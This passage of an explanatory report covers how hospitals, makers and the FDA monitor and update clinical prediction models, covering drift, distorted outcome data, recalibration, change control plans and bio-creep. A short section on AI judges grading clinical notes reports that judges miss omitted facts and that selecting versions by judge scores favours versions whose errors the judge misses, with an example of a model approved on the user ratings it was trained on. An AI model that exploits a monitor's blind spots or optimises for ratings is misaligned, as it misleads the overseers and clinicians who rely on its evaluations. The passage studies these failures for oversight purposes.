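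Both changes set off the alarm, but they call for different responses. After the awareness campaign, retraining would probably achieve little, because the link the model learned between inputs and outcomes still holds and mild cases are harder to detect. The hospital could lower the threshold or have a doctor examine people with mild symptoms. The new form of the disease has changed that link, so the model probably needs updating. Separate charts for mild and severe cases would show which change had happened. For models with many inputs, Feng and colleagues recommend methods that compare the original model with one refitted to recent data, since these respond only to changes in the link between inputs and outcomes.

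Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, which gives the consensus of an expert group hosted by Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator. They write that when the patients change, a model may still rank them correctly, but the number who score above the treatment threshold can change a great deal. A hospital could then treat many more people without anyone having decided to.

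A change in the inputs can also do serious damage even when the patients stay the same. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a software update to mammography machines that slightly altered the images. An unchanged AI model for breast cancer screening then recalled three times as many women for further tests. Their remedy is to reset the model's decision threshold for the new scanner software, a workflow change that a hospital could make much faster than the developer could retrain the model.

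In practice, several kinds of drift can happen together, and Rotalinti and colleagues say nobody yet has a reliable way to work out how much each contributes to a decline in performance.

### When a successful warning looks wrong

The methods above assume that the hospital can compare a prediction with what happened, but a useful warning changes what happens. If staff give fluids or drugs after the blood-pressure tool predicts a fall, the pressure may stay normal because the treatment worked or because the prediction was wrong. Feng and colleagues observe that the more effective an AI tool is, the faster its performance will seem to decline.

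Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Share of deteriorating patients whom the tool flagged | 80% | 50% |
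| Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 40% | 10% |

The tool has spared 60 patients, but it appears much less accurate in the records than it is. A better treatment would make it appear even less accurate.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how large this distortion can become. Using a published model and real patient records, they simulated staff treating more of the flagged patients and the treatment working more often. As both rates approached 100%, the model's AUROC appeared to fall from 0.86 to 0.24, although its true accuracy had not changed. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the patients who deteriorated tended to have lower scores than the rest, in this case because treatment had prevented deterioration in nearly all the high-scoring patients. A hospital that relied on the apparent AUROC might abandon a model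 that was still accurate.

Their solution is to estimate how many bad outcomes the tool prevented and add them back. The estimate depends on how much more often staff give the treatment since the tool arrived, and how much the treatment reduces risk. In the example, assume that nobody received the treatment before. Staff now treat 200 patients and lower their average risk by 30 percentage points, which prevents 60 deteriorations. The corrected sensitivity is then

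1 − (deteriorations among unflagged patients) ÷ (recorded + prevented deteriorations) = 1 − 20 ÷ (40 + 60) = 80%.

In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the method needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital thought that treatment lowered risk by only 20 points, it would count 40 prevented deteriorations and conclude that 30% of flagged patients would have deteriorated, instead of 40%. The hospital also has to assume, without being able to test it, that no unrecorded factor affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates. The method works only for tools that make a single yes-or-no prediction for each patient, so it doesn't cover Epic's sepsis model, which keeps rescoring each patient.

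As long as the tool affects care only through its alerts, it doesn't change what happens to unflagged patients, so the share of them who deteriorate needs no correction for the tool's effect. A rise in that share could be due to a sicker group of patients, but not to the tool's success.

Retraining on the distorted records can create a real fault in the model. Suppose a model has learned that high blood lactate predicts death. Doctors treat the patients it flags and many survive, so in the new records patients with high lactate often live. A model retrained on those records learns that high lactate is less dangerous and may stop flagging the patients whom the old model helped to save.

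Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this in 2023 using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They set a model to flag 90% of the patients who died and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. After one retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, depending on how often clinicians followed its advice and how well their treatment worked.

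Models can also make each other's data less reliable. When the simulated hospitals already used a model for kidney injury, the specificity of a new model for predicting death was 8% to 15% lower. When two models were used at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. An AI-QI unit that examined each model separately could miss the cause of these declines.

These losses come from simulations, and hospitals rarely know in advance how closely clinicians will follow a model. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation. Their main recommendation, reported in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, is to record which patients' care the predictions influenced. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, they also advise developers to simulate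 a model's updating strategy at each hospital before introducing the model there. Both recommendations seem sensible. The records would be useful whichever correction method a hospital chose, and nobody can recreate them later.

### Withholding warnings to get clean data

A hospital could get undistorted data by hiding the tool's warnings for a random sample of patients. Feng and colleagues consider this the best approach statistically, but say that hospitals need to examine its ethics.

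Hiding warnings can seriously harm patients. Suppose the hospital in the example sees 1,000 such patients a month and hides the warning for one in 20 of those the tool flags. Over a year, it would hide warnings for 120 patients, of whom about 48 would deteriorate. The hospital could then estimate the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate without treatment, with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. But prompt treatment would have prevented 36 of those 48 deteriorations. Staff would notice some of these patients without a warning, so hiding the warnings would cause fewer than 36 deteriorations, but no hospital could justify hiding them if it knew the tool was this effective.

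A hospital needs the data most when it doesn't know whether the tool still works. If it never collects them, it may keep a tool that has stopped helping, or retrain it on misleading records, and future patients would get worse care. Ansari and colleagues note that withholding a tool becomes harder to defend once it is part of standard care. But if the tool's benefit is uncertain, as with Epic's original sepsis model, patients in the sample might lose little or nothing.

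I think a hospital should normally rely on corrected estimates. It should withhold warnings only if those estimates suggest a serious decline and its doctors disagree about whether the warnings still help. It can also use data from periods when the tool is off for other reasons. For example, Michigan's sepsis alerts could not influence treatment while they were paused in 2020, although patients in the first wave of COVID-19 were not typical.

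Tracking whether patients' outcomes improve overall can't replace either method. Outcomes may fail to improve because staff ignore the tool or have no effective treatment to offer, or may improve because of the season or an unrelated change in care.

### No update, recalibration or retraining

Once a hospital is satisfied that a model's performance has declined and that its data are sound, it must decide how much of the model to change. The smallest change is to correct the intercept, which raises or lowers every predicted risk together. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used in one where 20% do. The odds of sepsis are 1 to 9 in the first hospital and 1 to 4 in the second, so the correction multiplies each patient's predicted odds by 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. A predicted risk of 10%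 becomes 20%, and a risk of 50% becomes 69%.

A fuller recalibration also adjusts the slope, which spreads the predictions out or brings them closer together. Retraining re-estimates all the model's parameters, so unlike recalibration, it can change how the model ranks patients.

Recalibrating a model and changing its alert threshold can have the same effect. A hospital that multiplies the predicted odds by 2.25 and keeps the threshold at a risk of 20% flags the same patients as one that leaves the scores alone and lowers the threshold from 20% to 10%. If the tool produces only alerts, the choice between adjusting the model and adjusting the workflow therefore makes no difference to patients. If clinicians also read the predicted risk, recalibration is better because it corrects the number they see.

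Recalibration is often enough. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven kidney injury prediction models over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks became less accurate.

Retraining needs much more data. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* refitted a risk score using data from 250 people in a newer survey. In all four surveys, this lowered the AUROC by about 0.04 compared with leaving the score alone. The typical sample included only 19 to 27 people who had attempted suicide, too few to reliably estimate how each input affects risk. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data to match it.

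Even a small update can do harm if nothing has changed. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, researchers simulated a constant event rate, and the models they kept updating ended up less well calibrated than the one they left alone. This is the same mistake as moving Deming's funnel after every drop. When the event rate was rising or falling, the model without updates drifted further from the truth each time.

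Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, turned the choice into a test. It uses the bootstrap, a method that draws many random samples, with replacement, from the hospital's recent patients. The test tries each kind of update on these samples and measures its accuracy on patients left out of them, which exposes updates that have merely fitted noise. It then recommends the simplest option whose accuracy is not clearly worse than the best. In simulations, it generally made these recommendations:

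| What had changed | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | No update |
| The mix of patients | No update or modest recalibration |
| How often the outcome occurred | Correct the intercept |
| The link between inputs and outcomes | Retrain |

The test favours simple updates, and when Davis and colleagues applied it to two models for US veterans' hospitals, small samples led it to recommend simpler updates than may have been ideal. An earlier test by Vergouwe (2017) also requires strong evidence before it favours revising a model over recalibrating it. This caution suits a model that used to work well, but it would have been a mistake with Epic's original sepsis model, which ranked patients poorly.

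A hospital can also automate the decision. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for patients in hospital with COVID-19. After every 500 patients, the system compared predicted and actual risk for the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the average gap exceeded 3 percentage points. All the updating methods gave similar AUROCs and much better calibration than the original model. The researchers chose recalibration because it needed fewer patients, and found that correcting the intercept alone was almost as good.

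That system updates a model only when monitoring finds a problem. The alternative is to update on a fixed schedule, which Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes as inefficient and sometimes harmful. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that regular updates can correct a decline in performance before anybody detects it, but a model retrained only on recent patients may lose what it learned from earlier ones. If a rare disease doesn't appear for a year, for example, the model may get worse at recognising it.

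### How much decline should prompt action

With enough patients, a hospital can detect a change too small to matter. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes two tests. The first checks whether the data have changed since the hospital introduced the model. If they have, the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the hospital set beforehand. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 94% would require no action, however certain the hospital was of it, but a fall to 92% would require action once there was enough evidence for it. The hospital would then look for the patients most affected, since an average can hide a much larger decline in one group.

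Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. The statistical guarantees that Dolin and colleagues want cover only errors due to chance. If treatment has changed the recorded outcomes, a valid test will reliably detect a decline that isn't real. The two-stage design can also miss real changes, because tests for changes in complicated data may have little power, and a shift that the first test misses never reaches the second.

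Rotalinti and colleagues add that the response should depend on how fast and how far a model has drifted, why, and what harm could follow. They suggest one threshold for a warning and a higher one for action. On the monthly chart above, a hospital might investigate at 29 misses, two standard deviations above the expected number, and intervene at 34. A sudden, large decline in the performance of a tool that decides which patients doctors see first might justify suspending it at once. A slow, small decline in a screening tool might need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. They don't give general figures for these thresholds, because a few more false negatives can be dangerous in one tool while a few more false positives are only inconvenient in another.

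### When another AI does the checking

Control charts need a count of errors, which is hard to get for language models that write clinical notes. There is no single correct note to compare with each draft, and one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week, far too many for clinicians to check. Developers therefore use AI judges, models that grade another model's output against written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) explains why a monitoring team should be careful with AI judges.

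Judges are especially bad at noticing what is missing. For example, a judge may not notice that a note leaves out a doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, although they detected added or altered facts well. In an audit of three commercial products, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital's chart could therefore show a large apparent decline in performance because someone rewrote the judge's prompt.

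High agreement with clinicians can hide these failures. If five notes in 100 are unsafe, a judge that passes all five and wrongly fails five safe ones still agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes.

The danger increases when a team uses the judge's scores to choose between versions of a system, because the team will tend to choose versions whose errors the judge misses. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings and then relied on those ratings to approve it. In one medical study, a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and 13.1 points according to a judge from another family of models. The prompt also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

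Abou Mrad and colleagues want independent clinicians to compare each new version with the old one, without knowing which is which, on cases that the developers have never used. The team should also decide in advance what results would make it roll back the change, even if the judge's scores improve. After release, clinicians would review random samples, including notes that the judge had passed, and a CUSUM chart would track how often the clinicians disagreed with the judge.

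An alarm on that chart could mean that the note-writing system, the judge or the patients have changed. To check the judge, the team can have it grade a fixed set of old notes again. If the grades differ from before, the judge has changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues say these proposals still need testing for feasibility and benefit. Current practice is looser. In one review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no human expert check the judge.

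### Hospitals that monitor their models

Vanderbilt, in Tennessee, has put parts of this routine into practice. In 2020 its researchers described a system that compares predictions with outcomes as the outcomes become available and alerts the IT team when a model deteriorates. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* reports that they later examined two models in everyday use at the hospital: LACE+, an outside model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and Vanderbilt's own model for the risk of suicidal behaviour. For each model, they divided the actual number of outcomes by the predicted number, so a ratio of 1 meant that the predictions were right on average. The two models drifted in different ways, which is a reason not to update every model in a hospital on the same schedule.

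Hospitals need to detect drift and also make somebody responsible for acting on it. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* draws on interviews with people who work with these systems, who commonly reported that models drifted. One interviewee described a model that performed very well for one group of patients but didn't work for others. Faust, Wilson and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic argue that existing research offers useful ways to detect a decline in performance, but that hospitals also need accounts of the wider difficulties of keeping a model working.

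Feng and colleagues describe three ways to divide the work between vendor and hospital. The vendor could do it all, using data from many hospitals, but it would be judging its own product. The hospital could do it all and choose the measures that matter most to its patients, but it would have only its own data to learn from. Feng and colleagues expect most hospitals to share the work, making local adjustments themselves and leaving larger updates to the vendor. Hospitals that train Epic's revised sepsis model themselves do more than make local adjustments, and each time they retrain it after its alerts have gone live, they risk the damage that Vaid and colleagues simulated.

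There is still little evidence about how well AI-QI units work overall. Feng and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that very few studies had tested continuous monitoring and updating on medical data, and that most of those used simulations or one private dataset. Vanderbilt's results show that a hospital can detect drift in models it is using, a necessary first step. A stronger test would introduce AI-QI units at some hospitals before others and compare how long faults lasted and how many patients they affected.

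Smaller hospitals may not have the statisticians for a full unit. They could still count the misses of their riskiest tools each month, record which patients' treatment followed an alert, and give a named person the authority to switch a tool off.

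## US rules for changes to AI medical devices agreed in advance

When a hospital unit finds that a vendor's model has become worse, the vendor can't always release a better one straight away, because a significant change to a medical device may need new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, US law has let makers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when they apply to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without applying again.

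### Why a maker may leave a known weakness in place

The FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most makers of AI devices use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, and the De Novo route covers new kinds of device with lower risks. On any of these routes, the maker generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which will often include retraining a model.

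Applying again takes time. For AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025, the median wait was 142 days, according to *2025 Year in Review* by the consultancy Innolitics. In the earlier example of a tool whose miss rate had risen from 5% to 7%, that delay would mean about 37 more missed patients at one hospital. Reapplying is also expensive. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that the cost may lead companies, especially small ones, to put off updates, which keeps obsolete models in use. They cite a study that found reported updates with new data for only 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices.

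The rules may not be the reason for the 2% figure. Some devices may not have needed new data, and some makers may have retrained their models without saying so publicly. Makers of high-risk devices often apply to change them. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that imply about 32 change applications for each device the FDA had approved through the premarket route.

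The FDA also has good reason to review changes. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that manufacturers have sometimes changed products mainly for financial reasons. Competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing, and a "new and improved" product may sell better whether or not it works better.

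### The three parts of a plan

The FDA set out what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued this guidance in August 2025, as Brown and Szewczyk report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The guidance is advice, and a maker may propose another approach that meets the law. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, however, the maker has to follow it. A plan has three parts:

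- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the changed device should reach. It also states whether software will make the change automatically and whether every hospital will receive the same version.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update.
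- The **impact assessment** sets out the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

The last part could catch faults in which a new component sets off an older one, such as the fault that made Waymo's cars pass school buses.

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes, and none may alter the device's intended use. A plan can cover changes to both the model and the workflow. Carvalho and colleagues describe two that the agency has authorised. The plan for Clarius OB AI, which measures a fetus on ultrasound images, covers changes to the model's architecture, its training and the processing of its output, and use with newer versions of the company's scanner. The plan for SleepStageML, which identifies stages of sleep from brain recordings, covers retraining and new thresholds for deciding whether a recording is good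 enough to analyse.

EU law makes a similar exception for changes that a provider has planned in advance, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

### From false alarms to a new version

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, and its plan allows this if sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original version's. The FDA leaves the figures blank. For illustration, the original version might catch 90% of unstable episodes and give six false alarms per patient per day, and the plan might allow the retrained version to lose no more than 2 percentage points of sensitivity.

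Nurses complain about the false alarms. The maker rules out other causes, such as loose sensors, and finds that the model is raising alarms over harmless changes. The maker then collects new recordings as the protocol specifies, and sets aside some patients' data for testing so that the developers can't train on it. It retrains the model and runs the old and new versions on the test data.

The new version gives four false alarms a day and catches 89.6% of episodes. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a loss of 1.3 percentage points to a gain of 0.5. The update passes because this interval excludes a loss of 2 points. The maker updates the label, tells hospitals what has changed, records the change internally and releases the new version without applying to the FDA for permission.

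If the interval had included a loss of 2.4 points, the update would have failed, even with far fewer false alarms and the same best estimate of sensitivity. The maker would then have to record the failure and keep the old version. The FDA allows a new test if root-cause analysis shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself, for example if a test computer crashed. This exception is reasonable but needs careful oversight, because a harmful update with a 5% chance of passing one test has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

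The FDA expects the maker to monitor safety and performance after release, and asks whether the plan includes criteria for rolling back an update.

### An update to a lung-scan tool

Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, has been through this process. It analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, before doctors resort to invasive tests. The original version used only the scan. Under its plan, the company added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity measurement is missing, the software uses the original model.

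Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, who include IMVARIA staff, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026). The new version found 37 of the 83 cases, compared with 34 for the old one, raising sensitivity from 41.0% to 44.6%. It correctly cleared 191 of the 217 patients without the disease, compared with 188, raising specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%.

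The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published percentages imply that the update corrected errors for eight of them and introduced errors for two. Updates to language models also introduce some errors while correcting others. If neither version were better, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the evidence that the update improved the tool is weak.

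The plan allowed version 2 to perform worse than version 1. Version 2 had to meet the same minimum standards as the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and could be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. For a tool that finds 41% of cases, a loss of 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. The company based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, which for sensitivity was 31%. A margin set this way reflects how uncertain the original study was, and has little to do with how much loss of accuracy would be acceptable for patients.

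A wide margin is tempting in a small study, because ruling out a loss of 2 points with 83 cases is very difficult. The wide margin did no visible harm here, because the result would also have met a margin of 2 points. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because neither version gets easier cases. But the patients' data date from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show how well either version works with today's scanners and patients. If a company used the same 300 patients to test a third and fourth version, its developers could gradually learn which designs happen to do well on those patients. The FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this.

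The update also did not fix the tool's greatest weakness. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

In a second outcome of the intensive-care example, the FDA imagines that the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, which the original could not do. The maker can't add this claim to the device's label without a new application, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. Predicting instability might save lives, so the delay might lead to some deaths. But the FDA has reviewed only evidence that the software detects instability, and a prediction could lead doctors to treat patients who would never have become unstable.

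The agency gives several other examples that would need a new application:

- a tool that helps clinicians assess skin lesions becomes an app for patients;
- a tool that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays starts to look for collapsed lungs too;
- an imaging tool uses data from a group of patients outside its intended use.

A planned change also falls outside the plan if the maker doesn't carry it out as promised. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the retraining, but the company has to use a different reference standard, the measure of truth it checks the model against. It must apply again, even if the new model is better. Otherwise, a maker could choose a new reference standard after seeing its data so that the update passed.

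The maker can ask the FDA to authorise the changed device, a changed plan or both. If the maker releases, without authorisation, a significant change that departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under the law. The FDA can then seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### Complaints, corrective action and recalls

A maker with an agreed plan does not need a new application for the changes it covers, but must still handle complaints and faults under the FDA's quality system rules. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that these rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard, since 2 February 2026. The FDA had judged the standard substantially similar to its previous requirements, so the basic duties are not new.

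Under the standard, a maker must investigate each complaint or document why it did not. It must decide whether to notify the regulator and whether the complaint calls for correction, corrective action or both. Corrective action must be proportionate to the fault's effects and must not make the device less safe, and the maker must check later that it worked. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a regulatory specialist's commentary on the guidance, notes that the standard also requires makers to gather information from various sources and look for trends, so only waiting for complaints is not enough.

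Some fixes are also recalls. The FDA defines a recall as the removal or correction of a product that violates the laws the agency enforces, and installing new software in a hospital can be a correction. An improvement to a device that already meets its specifications is an enhancement instead. The size of a change does not determine whether it is a recall or an enhancement.

Suppose the intensive-care software's label gives a sensitivity of 90%. If the software does catch 90% of episodes and retraining raises this to 93%, the update is an enhancement. If a bug makes the software ignore one brand of sensor, so that it misses nearly all episodes in patients wearing that brand, the repair is probably a recall, even if it changes only one line of code. A maker that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must generally report the correction to the FDA within ten working days of starting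 it. As at Waymo, whether to release a fix and whether the old version was defective are separate questions.

Gradual decline is harder to classify. Suppose the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 84% because hospitals have started to treat different patients. The maker can argue that the software works as designed, while a hospital can argue that it no longer performs as labelled. A maker with a suitable plan could retrain the model and release it as a routine improvement instead of a recall. Future patients would benefit either way, but with a recall notice, hospitals would also learn when the software had been missing more cases and could check on patients it had failed to flag.

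The FDA is unlikely to learn of such a decline from its adverse event database. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI after it reaches the market, points out that gradual degradation doesn't count as a reportable event. Each extra miss looks like one of the errors already disclosed on the device's label.

### How small losses add up

A plan lets a maker release a series of updates after testing each one itself. The device can get steadily worse even if the maker runs every test honestly.

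Suppose an update passes a test if its sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below the previous version's. Five updates that each lose 2 points would all pass, but together they would lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when regulators approve each new drug for being not much worse than the previous one.

Larger losses can also get through by chance. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Both problems are worse for software than for drugs, because a company can propose a new model every month.

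Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated several policies for approving updates. A new version was acceptable if it was better on either sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse on the other. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update was acceptable by itself, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

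The table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

| What a new version must be acceptable against | Small losses accumulate (final) | Quality rises, then fluctuates (final) | Every proposal is much better (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
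| Every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Comparing each update only with the last version allowed small losses to accumulate (bio-creep), and sensitivity fell by about 7 points. Comparing each update only with the original prevented this, but once the model had become much better than the original, an update could lose most of that gain and still pass.

The policy in the last row deals with both problems by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. It also limits the effect of chance by having the tests share an error budget. In the simulations, the chances of wrongly approving a harmful update could total at most 0.2 across the tests in a moving window of 15 rounds. If 20 harmful updates shared such a budget equally, each would have a 1% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be about 18% instead of 64%.

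Good updates need stronger evidence under this policy, so they may arrive later. When every proposal was much better than the version in use, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the simulation, compared with 77.1% when updates only had to match the last version. Feng and colleagues also tested a variant that restores some of the error budget whenever an update proves clearly superior, which raised the average to 75.7%. For a medical device, temporarily losing a point or two seems acceptable to avoid a permanent decline of 7 points.

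The FDA's guidance partly protects against a gradual decline in performance. It recommends that makers compare each update with both the original device and the last modified version. Suppose the original has a sensitivity of 80%, the first update raises it to 90%, and each later one lowers it by 2 points. If both comparisons allow a loss of up to 2 points, every version down to 80% would pass, and patients could lose the whole improvement. Also comparing each update with the best version so far would stop the decline at 88%.

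Stricter comparisons can still fail when patients or data change over time. Feng and colleagues designed their policies for settings where both stay much the same. In a simulation where two versions alternated as the better one, the strict policy approved updates that only looked good at the time. Sensitivity ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% without any updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up study, develops policies for shifting data because the earlier guarantees don't hold there. This limitation matters because a change in patients is one of the main reasons to update a model.

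Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review a device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic rules approving updates in between. The review could check for creep by running every released version on data from recent patients.

### Few devices have plans

Bio-creep through authorised plans is still mostly a future risk, because few devices have such a plan. A study in JAMA Health Forum found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024, with plans for 28 of 168 authorised devices (16.7%). Innolitics also found a higher share for 2025, with plans for 30 of 295 cleared devices (10%).

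These figures can't all be right if they count the same things, since 28 and 30 add up to more than 43. Carvalho and colleagues found only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024. The researchers probably used different lists of devices or different ways of identifying a plan. On any of the counts, at least five in six newly authorised AI devices lack a plan. The share is probably higher among the more than 1,500 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2026, because many were authorised before such plans existed.

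It is even harder to find out how often makers use their plans. An update that follows a plan needs no application, so it doesn't appear as a new authorisation in the FDA's records. The maker documents it internally and changes the label. Fibresolve's update is public because its developers published a paper about it. A short public notice for each update, with the test results and the version it replaced, would let hospitals and researchers see whether plans lead to better devices.

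Some public descriptions of the plans are also incomplete. In the JAMA Health Forum study, 90% listed the planned changes and 83% described the protocol, but only 72% reported all the elements that the FDA recommends. A hospital that buys a device with an incomplete description may not know how its maker will judge an update.

That study called the low use of plans a "missed opportunity" and said the barriers had not been identified. Cost is probably one of them. According to Carvalho and colleagues, preparing a plan takes regulatory, technical and clinical expertise, and following it requires continued spending on data and testing, which smaller companies may struggle to afford. A company also has to predict what it will want to change, and if it guesses wrong, it must still apply again after paying for the plan.

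### Whose job it is to notice

González and colleagues make the more basic criticism that the rules of recent years did not specify when a maker had to update a model, or who had to detect that it had become unreliable. They welcome the new plans but say the FDA still has not clarified what counts as a deterioration in performance. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) likewise objects that regulators have not said how makers should measure safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes that regulators require makers to keep showing that measures such as calibration stay within agreed limits.

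In its guidance, the FDA asks each maker to name the triggers for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift, and to explain how it will monitor the device and respond to unexpected problems. The agency sensibly leaves the figures to each plan, because devices differ in their benefits and risks.

In practice, manufacturers often can't see what happened to the patients their software assessed. Carvalho and colleagues write that hospitals still handle their systems manually and provide data through informal reports. Without better data from hospitals, manufacturers would find it hard to obey a rule that made them responsible for noticing every decline in performance.

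These replies explain why the FDA has not set one trigger for all devices, but they don't close the gap. Most AI devices have no plan, so their makers haven't named triggers to the FDA through one. A plan permits changes but doesn't require them, and the FDA doesn't treat a maker's decision to skip a planned change as a deviation. The quality system rules do require a response to known faults, but a slow decline may produce no complaints. The original Epic sepsis model missed most cases for years before researchers counted the missed cases.

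A better rule would require every maker to state the performance level below which it must investigate and tell hospitals what it finds. The rule should not require an automatic update, because a dip may reflect chance or faulty hospital data. Hospitals would have to supply outcomes for at least a sample of patients. Congress has already given the FDA some of the necessary power by allowing it to require that a plan include notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan.

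The FDA's priorities for 2026 include final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general and new frameworks for evaluating performance in everyday use, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. But the law firm also says the agency is relaxing its oversight of tools whose recommendations a clinician can independently review. If a tool no longer needs authorisation, the rules on changing authorised devices won't help keep it accurate.

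For generative AI, such as software that drafts clinical text, one question is whether another AI system could notice failures. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that makers could repeat benchmark tests on modified generative devices, and asked how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another system. Abou Mrad and colleagues object that the FDA didn't specify what evidence a maker needs when an AI judge has selected the update. They propose that clinicians independent of the process evaluate any such update, even when an authorised plan already covers it.

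## The EU AI Act on corrective action and substantial modification

The US rules on planned changes apply to medical devices and mainly bind their makers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many more kinds of system and also places duties on deployers. The Act uses the term "provider" for the developer that puts a system on the market. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI in products that need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, education and policing.

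Few of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main ones to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

### Who must notice, report and repair

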